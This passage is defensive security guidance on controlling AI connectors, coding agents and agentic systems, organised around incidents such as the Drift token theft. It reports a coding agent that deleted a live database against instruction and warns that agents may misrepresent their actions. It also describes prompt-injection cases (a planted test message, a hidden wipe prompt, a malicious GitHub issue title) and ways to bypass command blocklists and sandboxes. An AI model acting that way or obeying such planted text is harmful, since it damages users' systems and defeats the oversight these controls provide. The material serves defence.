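Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot, which companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft found an intruder had been in its GitHub account as early as March 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' access tokens.

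*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that Larsen, an analyst at Google, put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700. The attacker needed only a valid token, not prompt injection, and exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself.

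Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its losses. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it over the next few days, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off Drift's connections on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard from the vendors on 23 August, six days after the export.

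Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some of those support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. A support form that rejects text resembling a key would have reduced the number of credentials exposed.

Several controls might have limited the theft. A website chatbot probably needs to create contacts and look up a few records, but not to export every support case. Cloudflare recommends giving connectors the least access they need and restricting the network addresses they can connect from. An address restriction would probably have stopped the final export, which came from a server at a hosting company, unless the attacker could have run it from inside Drift's own systems.

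Cloudflare also recommends alerts for large exports. An alert alone would have been too slow here, since few security teams respond within three minutes. A cap on how much a connector can export would not depend on response time, but it would have to be well below the size of the whole dataset, because this attacker looked up Salesforce's usage limits before starting.

After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing its connectors' credentials every week. About four and a half days passed between the attacker's entry and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have fallen in that window about 65% of the time (4.5 ÷ 7). Even then, the replacement would have helped only if the attacker could not steal the new token from the same place.

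The attacker deleted the record of the export job, and Cloudflare reconstructed events from other logs. This is a good reason to copy logs out of the product as they are written. The available logs can also depend on the licence. According to a Google notice reproduced by Devicebase, customers with Enterprise Plus licences can see when Google's staff access Gemini app data. A buyer who needs that log should check whether a cheaper licence includes it before choosing one.

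To turn off Drift, Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, cancelled its credentials, and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions. Customers who had connected Drift to other products had more to do. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer could follow this advice quickly only if its inventory listed the connectors.

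### CISA's baselines for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes baselines of recommended settings for the two big office suites through its Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project. It finished seven for Microsoft 365 in December 2023. Duffy and Poland explain in *CISA Finalizes Microsoft 365 Secure Configuration Baselines* that CISA dropped policies that software tools could not verify. The baselines are therefore quick to check, but they leave out anything that needs judgement, such as whether a widely shared folder contains something sensitive.

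An order from December 2024, CISA's *BOD 25-01*, makes many of these settings compulsory for US civilian federal agencies. The list of required settings, as it stood in September 2025, has 51 for Microsoft 365. None of them names Copilot, but several restrict what Copilot or a connected AI product can reach:

- Only administrators may approve an application's access to the organisation's data, so an employee can't connect an AI tool alone.
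- A policy must restrict connectors in the default area of Power Platform, Microsoft's tool for building apps and automations.
- New sharing links must default to named people and to viewing only.
- Staff may share files outside the organisation only with existing guests, if at all.
- Audit logging must be on.

The rule on sharing links sets the default only for new links, so an agency can comply fully and still have last year's salary folder open to everyone.

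NIST's *Google Workspace Gemini 1.0.1 Checklist Revisions* (2026) lists a CISA baseline specifically for Gemini in Google Workspace, dated 27 July 2026. It is probably compulsory for federal agencies, because CISA adds each final baseline to the order's scope on issue. A baseline leaves that scope if CISA doesn't update it for a year, which is a sensible rule for products that change this often.

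Other organisations can download the Gemini baseline, or start from the settings in Google's own documentation. In 2026, a Workspace administrator could:

- decide whether the Gemini app may use Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and outside services such as GitHub, according to Google;
- delete conversations automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn history off, with 18 months as the default in Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*;
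- stop staff from deleting conversations or holding temporary ones, both of which are on by default in a Google notice that Threevector reproduces;
- limit Gemini Enterprise to certain devices and locations, an option announced in Google's *Context-aware access controls are available for Gemini Enterprise in the Admin console* (2026).

These settings affect one another. Gemini can use Gmail and Drive only if conversation history is on, and the shortest automatic deletion period for that history is three months. With history off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, but staff can't ask the app about their mail or Drive files.

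CISA provides a free tool for checking each suite. *ScubaGear*, the tool for Microsoft 365, reads an organisation's settings, compares them with rules written from the baselines, and reports the differences. The organisation can record in a configuration file which policies it has decided not to follow, and why. That file can serve as a tailoring record, like the one NIST requires when an organisation drops a control.

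ScubaGoggles does the same job for Google Workspace but is less mature. Version 0.6.0, described in CISA's *SCuBA security baseline assessment tool*, is an alpha release, and CISA warns that its results could be wrong. An administrator should therefore check the failures and a sample of the passes by hand.

### What the customer has to take on trust

These tools read the customer's settings but not the vendor's systems, so a customer could have passed every check in ScubaGear and still been open to EchoLeak. Customers also cannot see how a vendor stores its tokens. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in its cloud environment. It had also wrongly told customers at first that only those with a Salesforce connection were affected.

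A contract can fix where the vendor stores data, but a storage clause may not cover where the model processes prompts, so the customer should ask about both. Training terms can differ between customers of the same product, so each customer has to check its own licence. According to a November 2024 copy of Google's *Turn the Gemini app on or off*, Google could use the conversations of employees who had Gemini as an "additional service" to develop its machine learning. In slides from May 2025, Promevo promises Workspace customers that Google won't train models outside their organisation on their data without permission.

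A contract can also require prompt notice of a breach. If Salesloft had been required to notify Cloudflare within 24 hours of detecting the problem, Cloudflare would have known by 21 August instead of 23 August. This would not have prevented the theft, but Cloudflare would have had two more days to replace the exposed tokens.

Audit reports provide evidence that a contract can't. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to check the vendor's independent audit for gaps that affect their use, ask for evidence of AI-specific controls, and follow up on serious findings. Its controls call for such audits at least once a year. Copilot can change several times a month, so a report may describe a product that has since gained new abilities. An audit that ended in February 2025 would also have missed the intruder who had access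 to Salesloft's GitHub account by March.

Even an old audit report can show whether the auditor examined the AI feature and whether anyone tested how the vendor protects customers' tokens. If the report covers neither and the vendor won't answer questions about them, the customer can still use the product without connecting it to sensitive records.

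## Controls for coding assistants and coding agents

Customers have more to configure in coding tools than in most SaaS features, because much of the harness runs on the developer's computer and takes its settings from files that a company can manage. Coding tools also bring two risks that need different controls. A developer may accept code with a security flaw, which stays in the product until somebody finds it. The tool may also run a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database, and do the damage within seconds.

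A coding assistant mainly raises the risk of flawed code, although a developer could still copy a bad command from it into a terminal. A coding agent raises the risk of both flawed code and bad commands. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, from the US Defense Department, uses three slightly different categories: a developer with an assistant, an automated pipeline that calls an agent, and a team of agents. It calls for a different form of human oversight in each.

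### Keeping flawed code out of the product

*Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, points out that AI-written code isn't secure by default, partly because models learn from open-source code of varying quality. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Veracode chose tasks with a known opportunity for a flaw, so the rate in ordinary code is probably lower, and better models have since replaced the ones it tested. A company would learn more from counting the flaws in its own code than from Veracode's figure.

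Suppose a developer asks an assistant to fix how an app handles dates. The assistant suggests twenty lines of code and a *package*, code that someone else has published for reuse. The developer puts both in a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. If the company has made the main branch a *protected branch*, the code-hosting service blocks any change that lacks the required approvals and checks. Without that setting, a developer can add the change to the main code without them.

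A second developer then reviews the change. Reviewing well is becoming harder because AI tools produce more to read. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that business customers who let its coding agent work without routine prompts complete about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers have no more time than before, they have less time for each change.

Automated scanners can do some of the work because they are good at finding recognisable patterns, such as a database query that includes a user's raw input. They usually can't detect flaws such as one customer being able to open another's invoices, so reviewers should spend most of their time on permissions and business rules.

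Packages that a coding assistant suggests also need checking. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that assistants often suggest versions that were current when the model was trained but now have known flaws. It recommends auditing every AI-generated list of packages and rejecting any build that contains a known vulnerability. An audit finds only flaws that have already been reported, so it would miss a new malicious package. Models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one and wait for someone to install it. A person should therefore approve any package that the company hasn't used before.

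Developers can also give the assistant standing instructions. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, suggests telling it, for example, to use prepared statements for database queries and never to turn off security features. These instructions take a few minutes to write and probably prevent some mistakes, but the model may not follow them, so the scanner still has to run.

### OWASP's appendix on AI-assisted coding

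The coding appendix to AISVS has ten groups of controls, each with one requirement at each of three levels. For each group, the table paraphrases the level 1 requirement and one of the higher ones from OWASP's *付録 C* ("Appendix C"), a partly translated Japanese edition.

| Subject | Level 1 | An addition at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | A document explains when and how staff use AI to write or review code | Level 3: the team compares flaws in AI-written and human-written code |
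| Choice of tools | Each tool has a threat model | Level 3: the team repeats its evaluation after a major new version |
| Prompts | Written guidance forbids secrets in prompts | Level 2: software removes them automatically |
| Checking code | A person reviews all AI-written code | Level 2: scanners check every pull request that contains it, and serious findings block the change |
| Traceability | The team logs prompts and answers with the resulting change | Level 2: developers can cite the sources behind a suggestion |
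| Feedback | Developers can flag insecure suggestions | Level 3: the team tests the model after each round of fine-tuning |
| Infrastructure and pipeline files | The team tracks which files AI wrote | Level 2: the files need approval before they run |
| Agents' own changes | Agents cannot approve, merge, sign or deploy their own work | Level 2: agents' permissions stop them moving their work towards production |
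| Record of origin | Each AI-written item carries a record of the system that made it | Level 2: deployment software checks the record |
| Completeness of the record | The record names the model, the session and any human involvement | Level 3: the pipeline rejects items with incomplete records |

OWASP intends level 1 for every AI system and recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. This is good advice for coding tools because several written rules become automatic checks at level 2. The level 1 ban on agents approving their own work is also valuable and easy to test. A team can ask the agent to merge its own pull request and see whether the service refuses.

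A requirement to cite the source of suggested code would be hard to meet, because a model can't reliably identify which training examples led to a suggestion. Logged prompts can contain secrets and need their own protection.

The appendix protects much better against flawed code than against harmful commands. None of its 30 requirements limits what an agent can run on a developer's computer. OWASP covers agents in a separate chapter of the standard, but a team that adopted only the coding appendix would still need the controls in the rest of this section.

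### One command through a harness

Suppose the developer now gives the date problem to a coding agent, and the agent proposes this command:

```
npm install date-helper
```

The program npm downloads JavaScript packages. A package can include a script that runs during installation, so installing one may run a stranger's code with the developer's permissions.

1. **Permission rule.** The harness compares the text of the command with a list of rules, which can allow it, block it or require a prompt.
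2. **Sandbox.** If the command may run, the operating system limits the files it can write, typically to the project's folder and a temporary one. The limit also applies to any program the command starts, including the package's script.
3. **Network limit.** The command's only route out is through a *proxy*, a program that checks each destination against a list of approved sites.
4. **Approval.** If the npm site isn't on the list, the harness asks the developer, or a second model, whether to allow the connection.
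5. **Log.** The harness records the command, the decision, who or what made it, and the result.

Permission rules are the weakest of these controls because many different commands can perform the same action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted commands is safer if its entries are narrow, because the harness stops anything not on the list. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users in June 2026 had written a rule to allow some commands. Many had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

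The sandbox applies however the command is worded, but it also needs the network limit. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* explains that an agent with open network access could send out the developer's login keys, while one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Even with both limits, a malicious package can still arrive from the npm site, if that site is on the approved list, and alter the project's code, although its script can't send stolen files to the attacker's own server.

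Not every harness has all five steps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that the simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, had only cost and step limits as safety controls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the fullest set, with policy rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox for three operating systems.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

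The table compares the defaults for interactive sessions on a developer's own computer. The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's *Permission modes* and sandbox documentation from October and November 2026. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, so an administrator should check for later changes.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off; unavailable on Windows except through a Linux subsystem | On, including on Windows |
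| Files a command can write | With the sandbox on: the project and a temporary folder, except for protected settings | The project and temporary folders, except for protected settings |
| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on: no sites approved at first, and new ones need a decision | Off |
| Who reviews actions | A second model, called the classifier | The developer, for actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary |

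By default, OpenAI uses a sandbox to limit what a command can reach and asks a person about exceptions, while Anthropic has a model judge each risky action. Each offers the other's approach as an option, so customers can use both a sandbox and a reviewing model in either product.

Claude Code's sandbox has gaps that an administrator could easily miss. It covers shell commands, but not the agent's file-editing tools or its MCP servers. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the administrator has configured it to stop instead. The agent can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and a rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A developer who allows `curl`, a common download tool, to avoid a prompt may therefore have also allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

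Anthropic provides central settings that require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and turn off the retry. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) describes an equivalent file for Codex that restricts which sandbox and approval settings a developer may choose. A company can run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine to put every part of the agent behind one boundary.

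### Secrets and untrusted project files

Blocking a coding agent from reading credentials prevents it from leaking them. Passwords and access tokens are often in ordinary files in a developer's home folder, and commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read almost the entire computer, including those files. Anthropic doesn't provide a built-in list of credential files to block, so the administrator has to write one.

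*Masking* is a neater solution where it works. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to approved sites. A stolen placeholder is useless, but a hijacked agent could still use the real token's permissions on those sites, so the token needs narrow permissions as well. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available during environment setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

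The project itself can contain an attack. Bouras and colleagues list five places where an agent may encounter an attacker's instructions: the project's README file, the AGENTS.md instruction file, files that describe skills for the agent, code comments, and command output. Many harnesses load AGENTS.md automatically, so a developer who downloads a project to look for a bug may let its author instruct the agent directly.

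Settings files are riskier still, because they can change what the harness does. An MCP setting can name a program for the harness to start, and local MCP servers in Claude Code run with the developer's full access. Bouras and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on the code editor Cursor in which injected text led the agent to create an MCP setting, which let the attacker run commands on the machine. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the developer agreed to trust a project. One could run the project's code, and the other could leak API keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

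Both products now stop sandboxed commands from changing the agent's own settings, and both ignore some settings that come with a project. These protections have to be up to date to be useful. Rashidi reports that entrants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode, so the attacks had to work against agents in normal use.

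Editor extensions need the same caution, since they usually run with the developer's permissions and update automatically. A company should allow only extensions it has approved, and could wait a few days before installing each new version so that others have time to notice a bad one.

### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

One part of a coding agent's job may need a permission that would be dangerous in another part, and sandbox settings for a whole project can't solve this problem. CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, addresses it by fixing the agent's permissions before the agent opens any file.

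In the CapScope example, a developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. A coordinating agent gives the tests to a "runner" and the repair to a "patcher". An attacker has altered a test so that it prints an official-looking message telling the agent to write a new signing key into `src/auth/keys.py`. The key would let the attacker forge logins. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't include this file, because it is ordinary source code. A single set of permissions for the task wouldn't block the change either, because the patcher has to edit source code. CapScope lets the runner read and run tests but not write, so the harness refuses the change.

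The table breaks down the results of their test, with 75 runs for each arrangement.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attacker's action went ahead | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions per task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| One set per agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

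Most of the improvement came from splitting permissions between agents, and the list of forbidden actions made almost no difference. With CapScope, the model still tried the attacker's action in 34 runs, so the result doesn't depend on the model being good at spotting attacks. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Attacks remain possible only when an agent's permissions are wider than its job requires, or when the planted text influences which permissions the coordinating agent hands out.

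The extra time is a drawback, though the test setup caused part of it. With no person present to intervene, the model often repeated actions the harness had refused. Overly narrow original permissions caused only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs. The evidence is still thin, partly because every run used the same model.

CapScope doesn't replace a sandbox. Running a test loads the project's own code, so an agent that is only allowed to run tests can still execute code an attacker has added to the project. A team can apply the main idea without CapScope by giving the agent that runs tests an account or container that can't change the source code.

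### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to pay attention when a decision is about what they want done.

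Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, though they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

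The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Having a person check every command the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%, while bringing back most of the approval prompts.

The classifier is imperfect too. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, it missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Those attacks were harder than normal use, but a 7% miss rate is too high to rely on the classifier alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems.

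Codex has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, out of 720 attempts at prompt injection, mostly aimed at stealing data or money, 19.03% succeeded against Codex with full access and 5.83% with the reviewing agent. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

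### Frequent prompts or a tight sandbox

Frequent approval prompts let a person recognise mistakes that no rule anticipated, and they need no configuration. Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and some tools don't work inside them. A team that gets tired of failed commands may loosen the sandbox until it no longer restricts much.

The case for a tight sandbox with automatic approval is stronger for everyday work. The sandbox applies the same limits to the fiftieth command as to the first, and it leaves people fewer decisions to make. Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Security and Sandbox* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in testing. At that rate, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16, mostly about things that matter. Seeing fewer prompts may improve people's attention, but it won't necessarily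 make them good at spotting dangerous commands, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six of them.

If approval prompts are still too frequent, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow common safe work rather than training the reviewer to approve everything. For example, an administrator could add the one temporary folder a build tool needs to the sandbox, instead of letting the tool run anywhere.

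A sandbox doesn't check whether the code an agent writes inside it is safe. An agent could stay within every limit and still put a back door in the login page, because it needs permission to edit the project. That change becomes dangerous when it reaches customers, so the protected branch and human review matter as much for agents as for assistants. People's time is better spent on that review, and on approving the plan at the start, than on approving individual commands. Irreversible actions and those that affect live systems should still need a person's approval.

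### Three incidents and the controls that were missing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to make changes, but that instruction in the prompt was the only safeguard. His development and live data were not separated, so the agent had access to the live database. Replit then began to separate development and live databases automatically.

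The same month, an outsider inserted a hidden prompt into the source code of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, and AWS published it in an official version. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. AWS replaced the extension and said that an error in the code had kept the prompt from running. The outsider had exploited a build system access token with too many permissions. A token with fewer permissions would have prevented that method of access, and a careful review of the release might have caught the prompt.

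In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could take over releases of Cline, another coding tool. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) explains that the attack began with the title of a GitHub issue, a public report that anyone could file. Text in the title tricked Claude into running `npm install` on a malicious package. The package altered files shared by Cline's automated jobs, which gave it access to the credentials for publishing Cline's extension. A job that reads text from strangers should have no shared storage or other connection with the job that publishes software. Approval prompts wouldn't have helped much, because usually nobody is watching an automated job.

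### A minimum for coding assistants

The values in both tables are illustrative.

| Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Developers use work accounts, and software removes secrets from prompts | A dummy key in a test file never reaches the provider |
| The main branch is protected and needs 1 approval from somebody other than the author | The service refuses a test change without approval |
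| Scanners check every pull request and block serious flaws | A pull request with a planted flaw fails |
| The build rejects packages with known serious flaws, and a person approves new packages | A test build with an outdated package fails, and sampled packages have a recorded approval |
| Agent features stay off until someone has reviewed them | A test account can't turn on agent mode |
| Developers install only approved extensions, 7 days or more after release | A company laptop refuses an unlisted extension |

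### A minimum for coding agents

Coding agents need everything in the assistant's table except the ban on agent features, plus these controls.

| Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Commands run in a sandbox, and the agent won't start without one | A test command fails to write outside the project, and the agent stops when the sandbox is missing |
| Commands can reach only approved sites, reviewed every 3 months | A connection to an unlisted site fails |
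| Secrets are out of the agent's reach, and it has no access to live data | The agent fails to read a dummy credential file or sign in to the live database |
| The agent can't change its own settings, and a person approves each MCP server | An attempt to edit the settings file fails, and the list of servers matches the approvals |
| A person approves actions on live systems and any the team can't undo | A test request waits for approval and expires after 30 minutes |
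| The agent can't approve, merge or deploy its own work | The service refuses when the agent tries |
| Automated agents that read outsiders' text share no credentials or storage with release jobs | A marked file from the reading job never appears in the release job |
| Logs go to a separate system and stay there for 90 days | A test command appears within 1 hour, and the agent can't delete the entry |
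| The team can restore the code and data the agent can change | A restoration drill every 6 months succeeds |

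## Controls for agentic systems

Agents outside software development often take actions that no backup can undo, such as making a payment or sending a message to another company. Their controls must therefore apply to each action before it takes effect. One example is the procurement agent in the guidance from ASD's ACSC. People often call this guidance the Five Eyes guidance because agencies from the five countries in that intelligence alliance wrote it.

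Suppose the minor tool in the earlier scenario tracks deliveries, and the attacker who breaks into it wants to redirect a £48,000 payment for office equipment to a different bank account. The table lists each step of the attack and the control that would have limited the damage at that step.

| Step | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent wide access and reviews it only at launch | Least privilege, with regular reviews | The agent can't edit contracts at all |
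| The attacker takes over the delivery tracker | Approved tools and versions, and isolation | A tampered version doesn't load, or can't reach the finance system |
| The tracker uses the agent's access | Separate identities and short-lived credentials | The tracker's own identity can read only delivery dates |
| The agent changes the supplier's bank details | A permission check at every action | The finance system refuses |
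| The agent approves the payment | Approval that depends on the stakes | A person phones the supplier first |
| Other agents trust the result | Separate roles and limited delegation | The agent that pays checks the supplier's record itself |
| The logs look normal | Logs that record the cause of each action | An investigator can trace the payment to the tracker |
| Somebody notices | A halt, and actions that staff can undo | The money is still in the company's account |

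ASD's ACSC puts this attack under privilege risks, the first of its five categories. The second is design and configuration risks. In the ACSC's example, a support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and an attacker moves from that agent to those handling billing and refunds. Behaviour risks include an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a server running. Structural risks come from connections between parts, which let one agent's error spread to others. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent, person or design decision caused a result. The categories help a team look for problems it might have missed, but they are a poor way to organise controls, because a control such as separate identities helps with nearly all of them.

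### A separate identity for each agent

A finance system that receives a request from an agent needs to identify the agent (identity), verify that identity (authentication) and determine what the agent may do (authorisation). NIST is publishing a series of posts on all three for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers the systems that manage agents' identities. These posts add no requirement to SP 800-53, where NIST's sample entry for least privilege only suggests that organisations consider separate identities.

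The Five Eyes agencies go further and recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that the agent and the system it contacts prove their identities to each other. An attacker who knows the procurement agent's name would then also have to steal its key to impersonate it.

This control would stop the delivery tracker from logging in to the finance system as the agent, but the tracker could still return text that causes the real agent to make the request with its own credentials. The request should therefore also identify the employee the agent is working for. If a buyer named Sam asked only when some chairs would arrive, the finance system would have grounds to refuse a change to a supplier's bank details.

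Keys that never change, or that several agents share, are easier to steal and misuse. The agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, which is long enough to approve a payment. Limiting the token to one purchase order would probably help more than shortening its life.

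The UK's NCSC counts every credential an agent can use, including sessions that are already signed in, as part of the agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could affect (Mascellino, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). An inventory of only passwords and keys would miss a browser that an employee left logged in to the company's bank.

### Checking permission at every action

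ASD's ACSC recommends checking each request while the agent runs, instead of reviewing the agent once at launch. The checks go through a central *policy decision point*, a service that applies the organisation's rules. The finance system sends this service the agent's identity, the employee's identity, the action and the record affected. The service returns a decision to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person, and the finance system carries it out.

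The rules for the procurement agent might look like this:

```
read delivery dates             allow
draft an order                  allow
approve an order under £500     allow if the supplier is approved and
                                today's total stays within £2,000
approve a larger order          ask a buyer
change supplier bank details    ask finance staff
```

These rules would have stopped the change of bank details, however convincing the tracker's text was. They also limit what a compromised agent can spend to £2,000 a day, or £10,000 if nobody checks until the end of a five-day week. A cap on individual orders alone would not limit total spending, since the agent could place hundreds of small orders.

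Checking every action takes time, and the agent can't safely continue if the decision service fails. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, so the company would need staff who can place urgent orders by hand. The check also can't catch an order that follows every rule but isn't sensible, such as 400 staplers from an approved supplier for £499.

### Approved tools and isolation

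An approved tool list should give versions as well as names, because an update to a safe tool may be malicious. ASD's ACSC also warns of attackers who publish tools under names similar to genuine ones. Models choose tools partly based on their descriptions and choose persuasively described ones more often, so the agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions. With a fixed list, the harness can block unlisted tools regardless of their descriptions.

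The list may not help if the attacker has broken into the delivery company's server, because the tool's version on the procurement system wouldn't change. The harness should therefore also check what the tool returns. A delivery tracker needs to return only an order number, a date and a status, so the harness can reject anything else before the model reads it. This is harder for a tool that fetches suppliers' letters, because the useful content is free text.

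If the agent reaches the tracker through MCP, the CIS guide to MCP covers approving the connection and protecting its credentials, while the CIS guide to agents covers the decision to place an order. A company that used only the MCP guide could check its connections carefully and still have an agent with no spending limit.

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach from a compromised component. Like a coding agent, the procurement agent needs a sandbox. ASD's ACSC also recommends keeping high-risk agents in separate areas of the network. The delivery tracker should have no direct route to the finance system. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends using infrastructure only once where possible. Deleting the agent's working environment after each order also deletes any malicious software in it.

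### Approval by stakes, and actions that staff can undo

The agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent made that decision, an attacker could bypass approval for a payment by getting the model to classify it as routine.

They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the procurement agent, the result could be:

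| Action | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Yes | None |
| Order under £500 from an approved supplier | Usually, before dispatch | None, within the daily limit |
| Larger order | Often, for a fee | One buyer |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | A finance employee, who phones the number already on file |
| Pay a new account | Rarely | Two people |

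A company can also make actions easier to undo. A change to a supplier's bank details is easy to reverse in the database, but a payment sent to the new account may not be. If the finance system waits 24 hours before using new details, the supplier or a member of staff has a day to object. A short delay on outgoing email works similarly. Neither delay relies on anyone recognising the attack when it happens.

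ASD's ACSC recommends that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. Several agents could catch an arithmetic mistake, but they are weaker protection against a forged invoice because they may all read the same forgery, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. A better second check would be to compare the invoice with an independent record, such as the original contract.

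People also become unreliable at reviewing requests when they see too many, as the experiment with coding agents showed, so approval requests have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. The approver should see the original invoice and the supplier's old and new bank details, because the agent's summary might repeat the attacker's story. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, advises role-based training that includes AI scenarios staff might face. For example, a finance team could practise with a fake request to change bank details.

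The NCSC distinguishes between people who approve actions beforehand ("in the loop") and people who watch and can intervene ("on the loop"). Having someone on the loop works for the procurement agent only if there is time to intervene. That person can't recall a bank transfer that took three seconds, but could cancel a change held for 24 hours.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

An agent that can edit its own logs can hide a mistake or an attack. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. The harness, the finance system and the network proxy should write the log entries instead.

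Even a protected log may not show who caused a payment unless it records the text the agent read before it acted, the employee it was working for, the permission decision and any approval. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts alongside access logs and network traffic. In the earlier procurement scenario, an investigator could then see that the agent requested the new bank details straight after reading a message from the delivery tracker.

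The agencies also suggest checking what an agent says it is doing against the system logs. This could catch an agent that reports checking a contract it never opened. The agencies warn that agents may misrepresent their actions, so an agent's stated reasons are only a clue. Full transcripts are long and repetitive, so a company might keep them for three months and keep the much shorter record of payments and approvals for years.

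### Stopping an agent

In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. The NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the network and cut the connection between the agent and the model.

For the procurement agent, a halt might have five steps:

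1. The policy decision point refuses every new request from the agent.
2. The network blocks the agent's connections, including the one to the model.
3. The harness stops the agent, its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started.
4. The finance and mail systems hold its queued payments and messages.
5. Staff save its transcripts and working files for the investigation.

The first step is fast, but it doesn't stop a payment already in the queue, and some systems may accept an existing token until it expires. Speed matters because an agent that makes one request every two seconds will make 300 in ten minutes. NIST therefore recommends deciding on responses in advance and building systems that enforce them automatically.

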